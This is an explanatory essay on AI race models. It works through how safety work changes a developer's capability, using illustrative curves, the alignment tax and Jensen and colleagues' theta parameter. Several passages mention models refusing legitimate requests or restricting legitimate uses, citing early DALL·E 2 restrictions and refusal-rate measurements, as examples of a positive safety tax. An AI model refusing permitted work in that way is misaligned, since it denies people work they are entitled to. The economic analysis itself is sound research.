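# Marginal and average returns to safety work in estimating the complementarity parameter of AI race models

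## What safety work costs or earns a developer in a race

A race model is a formal model in which developers compete to be first or best with a risky technology and choose how much to spend on safety. Researchers in economics and AI governance use such models to work out how much risk competition leads developers to accept, and whether a subsidy, a rule or an agreement would lower it. Each model must assume something about how safety work affects the developer who does it. If the work slows the developer down, competition pushes developers to cut it, but if it makes the product better, even a developer who cares only about winning will do some. Language models seem to offer evidence for both assumptions. Training them to follow instructions also made them far more useful, while many later safeguards use computing power, take time or withhold answers that users wanted.

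### How race models treat safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race in which each of n teams has a capability c and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team chooses s = μ/(en) whenever that is below 1, where μ is the top of the range from which capabilities are drawn and e measures how much a team minds losing to another. If μ = 1 and teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster (e = 1), two teams each choose s = 1/2 and five teams each choose s = 1/5, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. These results depend on the assumption that each unit of safety, from the first to the last, lowers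 a team's score by one unit.

In most later models, safety work still slows a developer down. In the two-company race of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe step moves a company forward by 1.0 and an unsafe step by 1.5. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a laboratory's computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research lowers the danger but adds nothing to capability, so it affects speed only by using up computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, leave the effect of safety work more open, using a parameter, theta, that may be high, low or negative.

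The sign of safety work's effect on capability may matter more than these set-ups suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether pairs of human participants, choosing between safe and unsafe development, respond to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or the state of the race. As the title indicates, falling behind drove unsafe development. If real developers behave that way, a capability loss from safety work puts a careful developer behind and so gives it more reason to stop being careful.

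### What instruction tuning and RLHF do

With pretraining alone, a language model can only continue text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

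In instruction tuning, the simpler part of that further training, developers train the model on tasks written as instructions and paired with good answers. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, did this to a model of 137 billion parameters with more than 60 datasets, then tested it on types of task left out of the training. The tuned model beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and got no worked examples in its prompt, on 20 of 25 datasets.

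Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. RLHF counts as safety work because the people comparing answers can favour harmless ones as well as helpful ones, and Lambert lists safety among its early popular uses. RLHF also did much to turn chatbots into products, and this double role causes most of the confusion about its cost.

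### The safety tax

A safety tax is the capability, money or time that a developer loses by making a system safer. Machine-learning papers usually call it the alignment tax. According to the essay *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano popularised the term. The EA Forum's entry on it lists a 2017 text by Yudkowsky about added development time, followed by a talk by Christiano. *AI alignment landscape* (2019) is Christiano's post of an earlier talk, which mapped the work of making AI go well and included the tax. Rohin Shah described the tax in a comment on the post as the "extra technical cost for safety". Christiano thought that developers could the find the will to accept the tax, alone or by agreement, or that researchers could reduce it.

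Both responses assume that a developer loses something by aligning a system. The definition of the alignment tax by markovial and Dakara on the AI Alignment Forum ranges from "No Tax", where the developer loses nothing, to "Max Tax", where alignment destroys all performance. It does not include a negative tax, where the developer would gain from alignment.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the alignment tax and found that it was sometimes negative. They tested models with and without a very light safety measure, a prompt of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of writing Python code, small models did worse with the prompt, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a language test, the prompt slightly lowered scores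 at every size. They reported these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and warned that they did not show that more intensive interventions would carry no tax.

### Why one number misleads

For race models, the important point is that the first units of alignment work may raise capability strongly while later units only hold the developer back. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* illustrates this with cars. The first cars were so dangerous that making them safer was part of making them usable, but further safety measures eventually made the ride worse. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* makes a similar point about language models. Measured by usability, the tax has been strongly negative relative to the raw pretrained model for most uses, but content restrictions added afterwards may impose a positive one, for instance when a model refuses a legitimate request.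 Even *The case for a negative alignment tax*, whose main example is RLHF, concedes that a developer may still have to trade a marginal gain in performance against a marginal gain in alignment.

Some definitions make the argument exact. Let x be safety effort, the resources spent to make a system safer, counted in stated units such as weeks of work. Let C(x) be the capability response: the change in measured capability after x units, compared with none and net of what the same resources would have earned in capability work. The average return is C(x)/x, the capability gained or lost per unit over all units so far. The marginal return is the slope of C at x, the capability gained or lost from one more unit. Suppose that

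C(x) = 8x − x² capability points.

Suppose x units of safety work earn a developer a total return of 8x − x². The average return is 8 − x and the marginal return is 8 − 2x. These numbers are illustrative.

| Safety effort x | Total C(x) | Average return C(x)/x | Marginal return 8 − 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | not defined | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | −4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |

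Capability peaks at x = 4. Between 4 and 8 the average return is still positive, because the 16 points from the first four units have not yet run out, but the marginal return is negative and each further unit makes the system less capable. At x = 6 the average is +2 and the slope is −4. A developer who went on from 6 to 7 in the hope of 2 more points would drop from 12 to 7. (The loss is 5 and not 4 because the slope steepens along the way.)

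Two developers in a race are alike except that one stops at four units of safety work and the other goes on to six. The more careful developer is 4 points behind, with 12 points against 16. An analyst who has measured only the total effect at x = 6 might enter the average, +2 per unit, as a constant. The model would then put the careful developer 4 points ahead, with 12 points against 8, so the gap would be the right size but have the wrong sign.

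The opposite mistake is as easy to make. Removing all six units of safety work loses 12 points, but an analyst who has studied only the latest safeguards might enter −4 per unit as a constant and conclude that removing them gains 24.

The incentives also change. With a constant negative return, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that cares only about its score takes no precautions. On the curve above, the same team does only four units of safety work out of self-interest. Competition doesn't reduce those four units, but a fifth would require conscience, customer demand or regulation.

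Jensen and colleagues describe the safety tax as the "marginal" cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. But this compares a system that has had all its safety work with one that has had none, so it corresponds to the total, C(x), rather than the slope of the curve. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* wrote that alignment work may on average make AI more useful even though a safe version of some very powerful system remains harder to build than a dangerous one. The curve allows for this. If adequate safety took ten units, C(10) would be −20, and the developer would finish 20 points below where it started, despite its early gains.

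Another commenter on the same essay raised a serious objection to drawing the left half of the curve at all, arguing that RLHF improves performance because the people who judge the answers reward helpfulness. If they were told to ignore harmlessness, capability would be no lower and perhaps higher. On this view, the early gains come from product development, and the safety part of RLHF put developers at a disadvantage from the beginning. The essay's reply is that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its raw version, far more than a ban on rude words would, and that the gain is integral to how the technique works.

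The two sides disagree about whether a developer could have obtained the useful part of the work without the safe part. Where that is possible, the commenter seems to be right, and the curve for safety work alone starts near or past its peak. This would change what an analyst counts as x, but taking one number from the whole history would still be a mistake, because that history would mix two kinds of work with different returns.

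### Three senses of "early"

In the claim that early safety work leaves a developer better off, "early" can mean the first unit of safety work, work at the first stage of training, or work done years ago. Only the first meaning concerns the curve. It refers to the part near x = 0, which shows what a developer gains by doing a little safety work when it has done none.

The order of training stages is a poor guide to how the returns to safety work change as a developer does more of it. At the earliest stage, before the model exists, developers can filter the pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues cite a case in which researchers removed documents likely to teach harmful phrases, and the resulting model produced less harmful text but was slightly worse at modelling language. RLHF comes much later in training and often makes the model more useful. Either could be a developer's first safety measure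 or its tenth, whatever its place in training.

The date of safety work is also a poor guide to its marginal return. RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games, moved on to summarising text, and reached general instructions with InstructGPT in 2022, so its big gains for chatbots came early in the industry's history. But a developer with a new pretrained model in 2026 starts again near x = 0, and its first unit of instruction tuning may bring as large a return as any earlier developer's did. Units that hurt the developer also came early. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely, though *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that the products also differed in other ways.

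The whole curve can also shift over time. The same essay says the full sequence of alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 but about three months by the time of writing, because OpenAI could reuse code and data. The work therefore took less time at every x. An analyst who plotted the tax against date might mistake its fall for a rising return on further effort, when the developer had only become faster at the same steps. The car story can lead to the same mistake because it is told as history, but a manufacturer that left out the brakes today would still gain a great deal by fitting them.

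To use such evidence in a race model, an analyst therefore has to decide which parameter it bears on, which baseline to compare the safer system with, what counts as a unit of effort, which benchmarks represent capability, and at which x to measure the slope.

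## Choosing which parameter of a race model to estimate

No single parameter in a race model measures how far safety and capability go together. They can be complementary in at least three senses, and most race models fix some of these by assumption and omit the rest. Jensen and colleagues include an adjustable parameter, theta (θ), which they describe as a safety tax. But theta measures how capability affects safety, while most of the evidence from language models concerns how safety work affects capability.

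### Three meanings of complementarity

The own effect is how a developer's safety effort changes that developer's capability. On the curve C(x) = 8x − x², it is +4 points per unit of effort at x = 2 and −4 points per unit at x = 6. Tests that compare a model before and after safety training give evidence about the own effect, and people who say that alignment "helps" or "hurts" capability are usually referring to it.

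Economists normally call two inputs complements if more of one raises the return on the other. Safety work therefore complements capability spending if it makes that spending more productive, which is the interaction effect. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that catches faulty training runs and uses some of the laboratory's computing power (compute). The capability scores below are invented.

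| | Small compute budget | Large compute budget | Gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safety system | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| With the safety system | 47 | 104 | 57 |

The own effect is −3 points for a laboratory with the small budget and +4 for one with the large budget. The interaction effect is +7, because moving from the small budget to the large one adds 57 points with the system and 50 without it. A laboratory with the small budget could therefore measure a loss from its safety work even though that work raises the return to further capability spending. Askell and colleagues found the same pattern on Python tests, where a safety prompt hurt small models and helped large ones, though model size is only a rough proxy for spending. Gan allows for a related effect in the other direction, in which stronger models make safety research more productive, but leaves it out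 of the numerical results.

Complementarity can also hold between rivals. Their safety efforts are strategic complements if more safety from one developer makes the others want more too, and strategic substitutes if it makes them want less. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the paper (2026), a company that can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace should lead its competitors to slow down as well. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same response in the opposite direction, with each team reducing its precautions a little because the others have reduced theirs. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), all players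 choose the same level of activity in equilibrium, even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be equilibria.

Gan shows that the response can also go the other way. In Gan's model, each of N laboratories keeps a stake B if no catastrophe happens, and the winner of the race gets an extra prize Π. If the laboratories start level and one slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up when it is smaller. With two laboratories the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times the stake, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. Gan's baseline has three laboratories and a ratio of exactly three, so when one slows down slightly, the others don't change speed.

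Nobody could learn from a benchmark whether rivals match each other's caution. That depends on the prize, the number of competitors and what each would lose in a catastrophe, and it can change while the own effect stays the same. The rest of this section therefore covers the own effect and theta, which analysts can easily confuse.

### What the models assume about the own effect

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the own effect is always −1, but how much this matters depends on μ, the top of the range of capabilities. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. Full safety lowers a team's score by the whole gap between the most and least capable possible teams if μ = 1, and by a tenth of that gap if μ = 10. An analyst could estimate μ, but no value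 of it would let safety work raise a team's score. The game in *Humans Are More Diverse* has the same limitation. Its races last nine rounds on average, so a company that always takes the safe step should expect to finish 4.5 steps behind one that never does.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so safety work slows a firm down by using resources that could have gone into speed. Gan makes a similar assumption about compute, and Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that safety testing slows a developer's progress. In models like these, an analyst can ask how much speed a given quantity of resources would have added. The models leave out safety work that makes the product better.

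The change of sign in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results concerns a different relationship, the effect of resources on risk. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on what the paper calls conditional doom risk reverses at a critical market size. The Harris School of Public Policy account explains that when there are few competitors, extra resources may improve safety because developers can afford to spend on both speed and safety. A test showing that RLHF made a chatbot more capable would not be evidence for this effect.

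*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the own effect as a derivative and states an explicit condition on its sign. In its model of an arms race between two economies, each side cuts alignment to the minimum viable level if alignment slows the growth of capability. On the curve used here, that condition holds only past x = 4, so each side would stop cutting at four units.

Some models have no own effect to estimate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose only how fast to develop. A safety threshold advances at a constant speed that neither firm can alter, and the danger begins when the more capable firm passes it. An analyst could use evidence about the pace of safety research to set that speed, but the model has no parameter for the capability a firm gains or loses through its own safety work. The firms' choices still depend on each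 other. At intermediate levels of danger, there is one equilibrium in which both firms race and another in which both show restraint.

*International Races for Risky Technologies (2022)* examines how the sharpness of the trade-off between safety and performance affects the risks two competing states take. Jensen and colleagues also make the strength of a trade-off adjustable, through the parameter theta. Because theta can be negative, it looks like the natural parameter to estimate with evidence about a negative safety tax.

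### Theta and its threshold

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys compute and divides it between safety, Xs, and performance, Xp. Two equations turn the compute into results:

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

p = B · Xp^β

Here p is performance and s is safety, measured as the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. Alpha (α) is the percentage rise in s from one percent more safety compute, and beta (β) is the percentage rise in p from one percent more performance compute.

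Theta (θ) is the percentage fall in safety when performance rises by one percent and safety spending stays the same. Suppose a developer whose odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1 (s = 9) doubles its performance and spends nothing more on safety. If θ = 1, the odds halve to 4.5 and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90 to about 82 percent. If θ = 0.25, the chance falls only to about 88 percent. If θ is negative, the more capable system is safer for the same safety spending.

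The developers then compete for a prize. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so one with 60 points against a rival's 40 wins with a probability of 60 percent. In the basic version any developer can cause a disaster, whoever wins. If σ is the chance that nobody does, q the developer's chance of winning, d its loss in a disaster and r the price of compute, its expected payoff is

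u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp).

The main result about theta concerns the price of compute. When the developers are identical, dearer compute raises the chance of a safe outcome if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues checked this by solving the model numerically for many parameter values, since they could not prove it algebraically. (One sentence in their introduction gives the inequality the other way round, but the formal claim and the figure that illustrates it agree with the version here.)

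They explain the result by noting that multiplying both kinds of spending, Xs and Xp, by the same number c multiplies safety, the odds of avoiding disaster, by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α = β = 0.5, so that the threshold for θ is 1, and expensive compute makes a developer halve both kinds of spending. If θ = 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by about 19 percent, because building a less capable system reduces the danger by more than the lost safety work increases it. If θ = 0.25, the odds fall by about 23 percent.

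Theta also determines how much extra safety work a developer needs as its systems improve. To double performance while keeping s constant, the developer must multiply safety compute by 2^(θ/α). With α = 0.5, it needs four times the safety compute if θ = 1 and about 1.4 times if θ = 0.25. With β = 0.5, doubling performance also takes four times the performance compute. The table starts with a developer that uses 10 units of compute on safety and 90 on performance.

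| θ | Safety compute after doubling performance | Performance compute | Safety's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5 | 360 | 1.4% |
| 0 | 10 | 360 | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 14.1 | 360 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 80 | 360 | 18.2% |

At the threshold, θ = 1, the developer can stay equally safe by devoting a constant tenth of its compute to safety. Above the threshold, it has to devote a growing share.

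### Why before-and-after tests do not estimate theta

Theta describes how performance affects safety. Running the same benchmark on a model before and after safety training instead measures how safety effort affects performance, and neither relationship determines the other.

Safety spending does not appear in the model's equation for performance, so if a developer adds safety compute and leaves performance compute alone, its performance does not change. If its total compute is fixed and it moves a tenth of its performance compute to safety, its performance falls by about 5 percent when β = 0.5, whether θ is 2, 0 or −1. Within this model, an analyst could at most learn something about β from a before-and-after comparison of performance.

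Suppose that two units of instruction tuning raise a chatbot's score by 12 points, as on the curve C(x). An analyst who took this as a negative safety tax might set θ = −0.5, which would mean that more capable systems are easier to make safe. The 12-point gain is not evidence for that claim. Because any negative θ is below α/β, the race model would then imply that cheaper compute makes a race between identical developers safer, and the analyst might recommend a general compute subsidy as a result.

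Jensen and colleagues' wording makes the mistake easy to make. They write that a high theta means "a large cost to performance in investing in safe systems", which describes the own effect. They suggest that theta might be low or negative where only safe products perform well in the market, and give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both safe and capable. The example is sensible, but in it safety makes a product more attractive, and the performance equation has no term for that. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, more accurately describes theta as determining how the cost of safety scales with performance.

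Someone might object that a trade-off must run both ways, so that if more performance makes safety harder, more safety must make performance harder. In one situation the equations do connect safety work to performance. Suppose a regulator requires a certain level of s. Rearranging the safety equation then gives the highest performance that the developer may reach:

p = (A · Xs^α / s)^(1/θ).

With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, one percent more safety compute allows about half a percent more performance. A developer held back by the rule would reasonably count this as a benefit of safety work. But the benefit is permission to use a more capable system, which the developer must still pay to build. It would not appear in a comparison of the same system before and after safety training, and its sign is the opposite of what the objection predicts.

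### What evidence would bear on theta

Evidence about theta has to compare systems of different capability. A safety tax function is a useful way to present this evidence. It gives the amount of safety investment a dangerous technology needs at each level of capability.

Some technological problems need little further investment once solved. Error-correcting codes handle noisy signals, and fire-resistant materials protect buildings much larger than those they were first designed for. For problems like these, the function rises and then levels off. In computer security it keeps rising, because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. Many problems combine the two, requiring a large initial effort and then a smaller permanent one.

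In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the safety compute needed to keep s constant is proportional to p^(θ/α). On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope θ/α. If θ is zero, the line is flat and the developer can keep safety investment constant as capability grows. If θ is positive, the required investment rises, and it rises in proportion to performance compute when θ = α/β. The threshold for compute prices is therefore also the point at which a constant safety share is enough.

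To estimate θ, a researcher could choose a safety standard, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers under attack, and record how much safety work each of several increasingly capable models needs to meet it. If a model with twice the performance needs four times the work, θ/α is 2. The researcher would then vary the safety work on one model to find α. If four times the work doubles the odds of a safe answer with performance unchanged, α is 0.5 and θ is 1. The researcher could also estimate θ directly by applying the same safety programme to every model and measuring how fast the odds of a safe answer fall as performance rises.

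Little evidence of this kind exists. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied how safety scales with compute far less than how performance does. They cite Bai and colleagues' finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as the number of parameters grows. This finding compares models of different sizes, as an estimate of theta must. But a larger model might become more harmless because its safety training works better or because it is more capable to begin with, and separating these explanations would require varying safety work and performance independently. Harmlessness in conversation is also a weak proxy for s, the odds of avoiding a disaster that nobody has yet observed.

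Theta may not be constant. The safety investment a technology requires could rise steeply at some levels of capability and level off at others, so a line fitted to today's models would give only the local slope. If the steepest part lies at a level no developer has reached, the estimate will be too low where it matters most. The slope may also depend on how much risk people will accept. As performance rises, keeping the chance of disaster below one in a thousand might become harder much faster than keeping it below one in ten. The equation doesn't allow for this, because a stricter standard multiplies the required safety compute by the same factor at every level of performance.

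### Adding the capability response to the performance equation

Before-and-after tests are evidence about the own effect, so an analyst who wants to use them needs a model with an own effect that can take either sign. A small change to the performance equation provides one. Suppose that a developer has a fixed amount of compute, X, and uses x units of it for safety. Its performance is

p = B · X^β + C(x).

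The first term is the performance the developer would reach by using all its compute, X, for capability work. The second is the capability response, which already subtracts the performance the x units would have added there. The first term must use X rather than X − x, because subtracting x there would count the same loss twice.

Several of the earlier assumptions are special cases of this equation. Armstrong and colleagues' score has C(x) = −x. Jensen and colleagues' original equation has C(x) = B(X − x)^β − B·X^β, which is negative for any safety spending. With B = 10, X = 100 and β = 0.5, a developer that spends nothing on safety has 100 points of performance, and one that spends 10 units has about 95. Unlike both of these, the curve 8x − x² rises before it falls.

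Suppose a developer with the payoff described above chooses how much safety work to do, and let C′(x) be the slope of C at x. The compute bill is now constant, so it doesn't affect the choice. One more unit of safety work has two effects.

- It changes performance by C′(x) points. If each point raises the chance of winning by g, this is worth σ · g · C′(x).
- It changes the chance of a safe outcome. The work itself raises that chance by k, and each extra point of performance lowers it by h, so the total change is k − h · C′(x). The developer values this at q + d, because a disaster would cost it both its expected prize and the loss d.

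At the best choice, assuming that the developer does some safety work but does not spend everything on it, these effects add up to zero:

σ · g · C′(x) + (q + d) · [k − h · C′(x)] = 0.

Solving for the slope gives

C′(x) = −(q + d) · k / [σ · g − (q + d) · h].

The denominator is the value to the developer of one more point of performance, after allowing for the danger it adds. If this is positive, the slope at the chosen x must be negative. The developer continues safety work past the peak of the curve and stops when the loss in competitiveness from the next unit would equal the gain in safety.

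The average return C(x)/x does not appear in the condition. The total C(x) matters only as part of current performance, which an analyst can measure without knowing how much of it came from safety work. Theta enters through h, the danger added by a point of performance. A model can therefore need both theta and the slope of C, but they measure different things and require separate evidence.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a simple numerical example. Let ten units of safety work make a system completely safe, so that x units give a probability of success of x/10, and replace the score c − s with c + C(x). As in the original version without information, no team knows anyone's capability. An extra unit raises a team's chance of success by 0.1, which matters if the team wins, and it wins with probability 1/n. The unit also changes the team's chance of winning by C′(x)/μ. Beating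 another team is worth e · x/10, where e is again the enmity between teams. Setting the sum of the two effects to zero gives

x · C′(x) = −μ/(en).

Only the slope of C matters here. With μ = 48 points, e = 1 and two teams, the solution on the curve 8x − x² is x = 6, where the slope is −4. The table compares the resulting chance of disaster with the chance an analyst would predict by treating the return to safety work as constant.

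| Number of teams | Whole curve | Constant return of −4 | Constant return of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 76% | 0% |
| Very many | 60% | 100% | 0% |

The constant of +2 is the average return at x = 6. An analyst who used it would conclude that every extra unit of safety work made a team both safer and more competitive, so all teams would choose complete safety. The constant of −4 is the marginal return at the same point. It gives the right answer for two teams but fails when the number of teams changes, because the teams then move to a part of the curve with a different slope. No team does fewer than four units, however many teams compete.

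This version assumes that C(x) is the same whatever the developer's total compute, so it leaves out the interaction effect. To include it, the analyst would have to let C depend on X as well as x, and would need tests of safety work at several compute budgets.

### Why a constant elasticity cannot change sign

Economists often assume a constant elasticity, meaning that a one percent increase in an input always changes output by the same percentage. Both equations of Jensen and colleagues have this form. An analyst might want to keep it and add safety effort to the performance equation as another factor:

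p = B · Xp^β · x^γ.

The slope of performance p with respect to safety effort x is then γp/x. Since p and x are both positive, the slope always has the same sign as gamma (γ). Every unit of safety work therefore raises performance if gamma is positive and lowers it if gamma is negative. No value of gamma can describe a developer whose early safety work raises performance and whose later work lowers it.

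Suppose a developer has 100 points of performance without any safety work, and x units of safety work add 8x − x² points. It then has 112 points after either two units or six. An analyst who fitted the constant-elasticity equation to those two observations would find γ = 0 and conclude that safety work had no effect on performance. But a little more safety work would raise performance at x = 2 and lower it at x = 6.

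Estimating gamma from the rising part alone can also overstate performance at higher levels of safety work. The developer has 107 points after one unit and 115 after three, which gives a gamma of about 0.066. The equation would then predict about 123 points after eight units, when the developer would actually be back at 100. The equation also fails at x = 0, where a positive gamma implies that a developer who does no safety work has zero performance. Replacing x with 1 + x fixes that problem, but the slope still can't change sign.

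A quadratic such as 8x − x² is one of the simplest forms that can rise and then fall. To estimate its two coefficients, an analyst needs to know the same developer's performance with no safety effort and at two or more other levels.

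## Choosing the baseline and the unit of safety effort

An analyst estimating a capability response has to decide which model to treat as having had no safety work, and how to measure the work done since. Published estimates of the safety tax differ on both points, so two papers can study similar models and disagree even about the sign of the tax.

### Six baselines

| Baseline | Question the comparison answers |
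|---|---|
| The raw pretrained model | What did all the later training do for a model that could only continue text? |
| The pretrained model with a good prompt | What did training add that a skilled user could not have got by asking well? |
| The instruction-tuned model before RLHF | What did training on human preferences add or remove? |
| The helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has no training to refuse harmful ones | What does harmlessness cost a product that already works? |
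| The same model under the previous safeguard setting | What did the latest safety measure change? |
| A model on which the developer spent the same resources on capability work | Did the safety work leave the developer ahead or behind? |

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the pretrained model's score minus the safety-trained model's score. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) uses a later baseline, comparing a model before and after RLHF. Changing the baseline model's prompt also affects the comparison. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time over raw GPT-3, but only 71 percent of the time over GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt.

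The baseline also has to match the finished model in everything except safety work. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which measures how much safety training lowers performance in different languages, compares each safety-trained model with an unaligned one for this reason. Suppose a safety-trained model scores 80 in English and 60 in Swahili. If the model scored 85 and 65 without the safety training, the training lowered its score by 5 points in each language, and the 20-point gap between the languages existed before the training.

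*QA-LIGN* (2025) shows how much the measured effect of safety training can depend on the baseline. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its safety-trained model scored 4.09 percent above an uncensored baseline and nearly 2 percent above a model given 100 steps of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its score was within 0.15 percent of that of a model given 800 steps of DPO.

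The same thing happens on the curve C(x) = 8x − x². Suppose the raw model is at x = 0, the instruction-tuned model at x = 2, the helpful-only model at x = 4 and the finished product at x = 6. The finished product is 12 points above the raw model, level with the instruction-tuned model and 4 points below the helpful-only model. Depending on the baseline, its developer could truthfully report a large bonus, no tax or a tax. None of these differences measures the slope at x = 6, which is −4 points per unit. A comparison with the previous safeguard setting comes closer. If that setting was x = 5.5, capability has fallen from 13.75 to 12 points, or by 3.5 points per unit.

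Averaging over models at different stages of training blurs the baseline further. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measures how much more often models refuse sensitive questions than benign ones. The difference is 11.5 points for instruction-tuned models but 7.3 points for all 26 models tested, because the full set includes raw and lightly trained models that barely refuse anything.

A race model usually needs the comparison with capability work, because it compares a developer with rivals that could have spent similar resources differently. Comparison with the helpful-only model suits a narrower question, such as how much capability a developer would gain by dropping its refusals. To find the slope, an analyst should start from the previous setting and subtract what the extra effort would have produced in capability work.

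### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of safety effort is the value of the best alternative use of that effort. The definition of C(x) subtracts this cost, but a before-and-after test does not. Suppose the developer would have gained 6 points from each unit of safety effort by spending it on capability work instead. Then the safety work itself must improve the model by 14x − x² for the net response to be 8x − x².

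| Safety effort x | Improvement in a before-and-after test | Capability work given up | Net response C(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 6 | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| 7 | 49 | 42 | 7 |
| 8 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

For a developer at six units of safety work, a seventh improves the model by 1 point, while a rival who puts the same unit into capability work gains 6, so the developer loses 5 points relative to that rival. A developer who looked only at the before-and-after test would see the 1-point gain as a reason to continue. At eight units the model is 48 points better than the raw one, the same gain that eight units of capability work would have produced.

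The choice of baseline changes what it means for safety work to complement capability. In a before-and-after test, safety work counts as a complement if it improves the model at all. When the alternative is capability work, it has to improve the model more than capability work would have. Between four and seven units on this curve, more safety work still improves the model, but more slowly than capability work would.

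Whether to subtract the opportunity cost depends on the race model. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so the analyst needs the return net of opportunity cost. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers can buy more compute, and their payoff already includes the cost of safety compute. An analyst who added a capability response to that model should use the before-and-after improvement, because also subtracting the lost capability work would count the cost of safety twice.

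The opportunity cost also depends on where the resources come from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. In the model, the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving its share cuts its speed to about 71 percent of the original level.

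Suppose this laboratory doubles its safety share to 10 percent. If it takes the compute from capability research, that research runs about 5 percent slower, and an 18-month development period lasts about 18.6 months. The delay is less than 5 percent because the laboratory's stock of compute keeps growing. If it takes the compute from customers, they get less service and capability arrives on the same dates, though the lost revenue might reduce what a real laboratory could spend on research later.

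Some safety choices use almost no resources. Jensen and colleagues distinguish between performance that comes from investment and performance that depends on how a developer sets up its product, such as whether a self-driving mode works only on highways or also on city streets. Restricting the mode to highways makes the car less useful without using any compute. For choices like this, the analyst should record the setting itself and compare it with the previous one.

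### One-time and recurring costs

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, separates three kinds of cost in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a loss of performance compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, compute and pay for the people who judge answers.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

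A performance tax recurs every time the model is used. Leike proposes measuring it by how much more inference compute, the compute used to answer requests, the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model has to write two answers to every request and keep the better one, it uses twice the compute and the tax is 100 percent.

Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10 percent and gets a tax of 40 percent, but this includes the compute those tasks would have used anyway. A tenth of the tasks now use four times as much compute and the rest use the same amount, so the total is 130 percent of the original and the tax, by his definition, is 30 percent.

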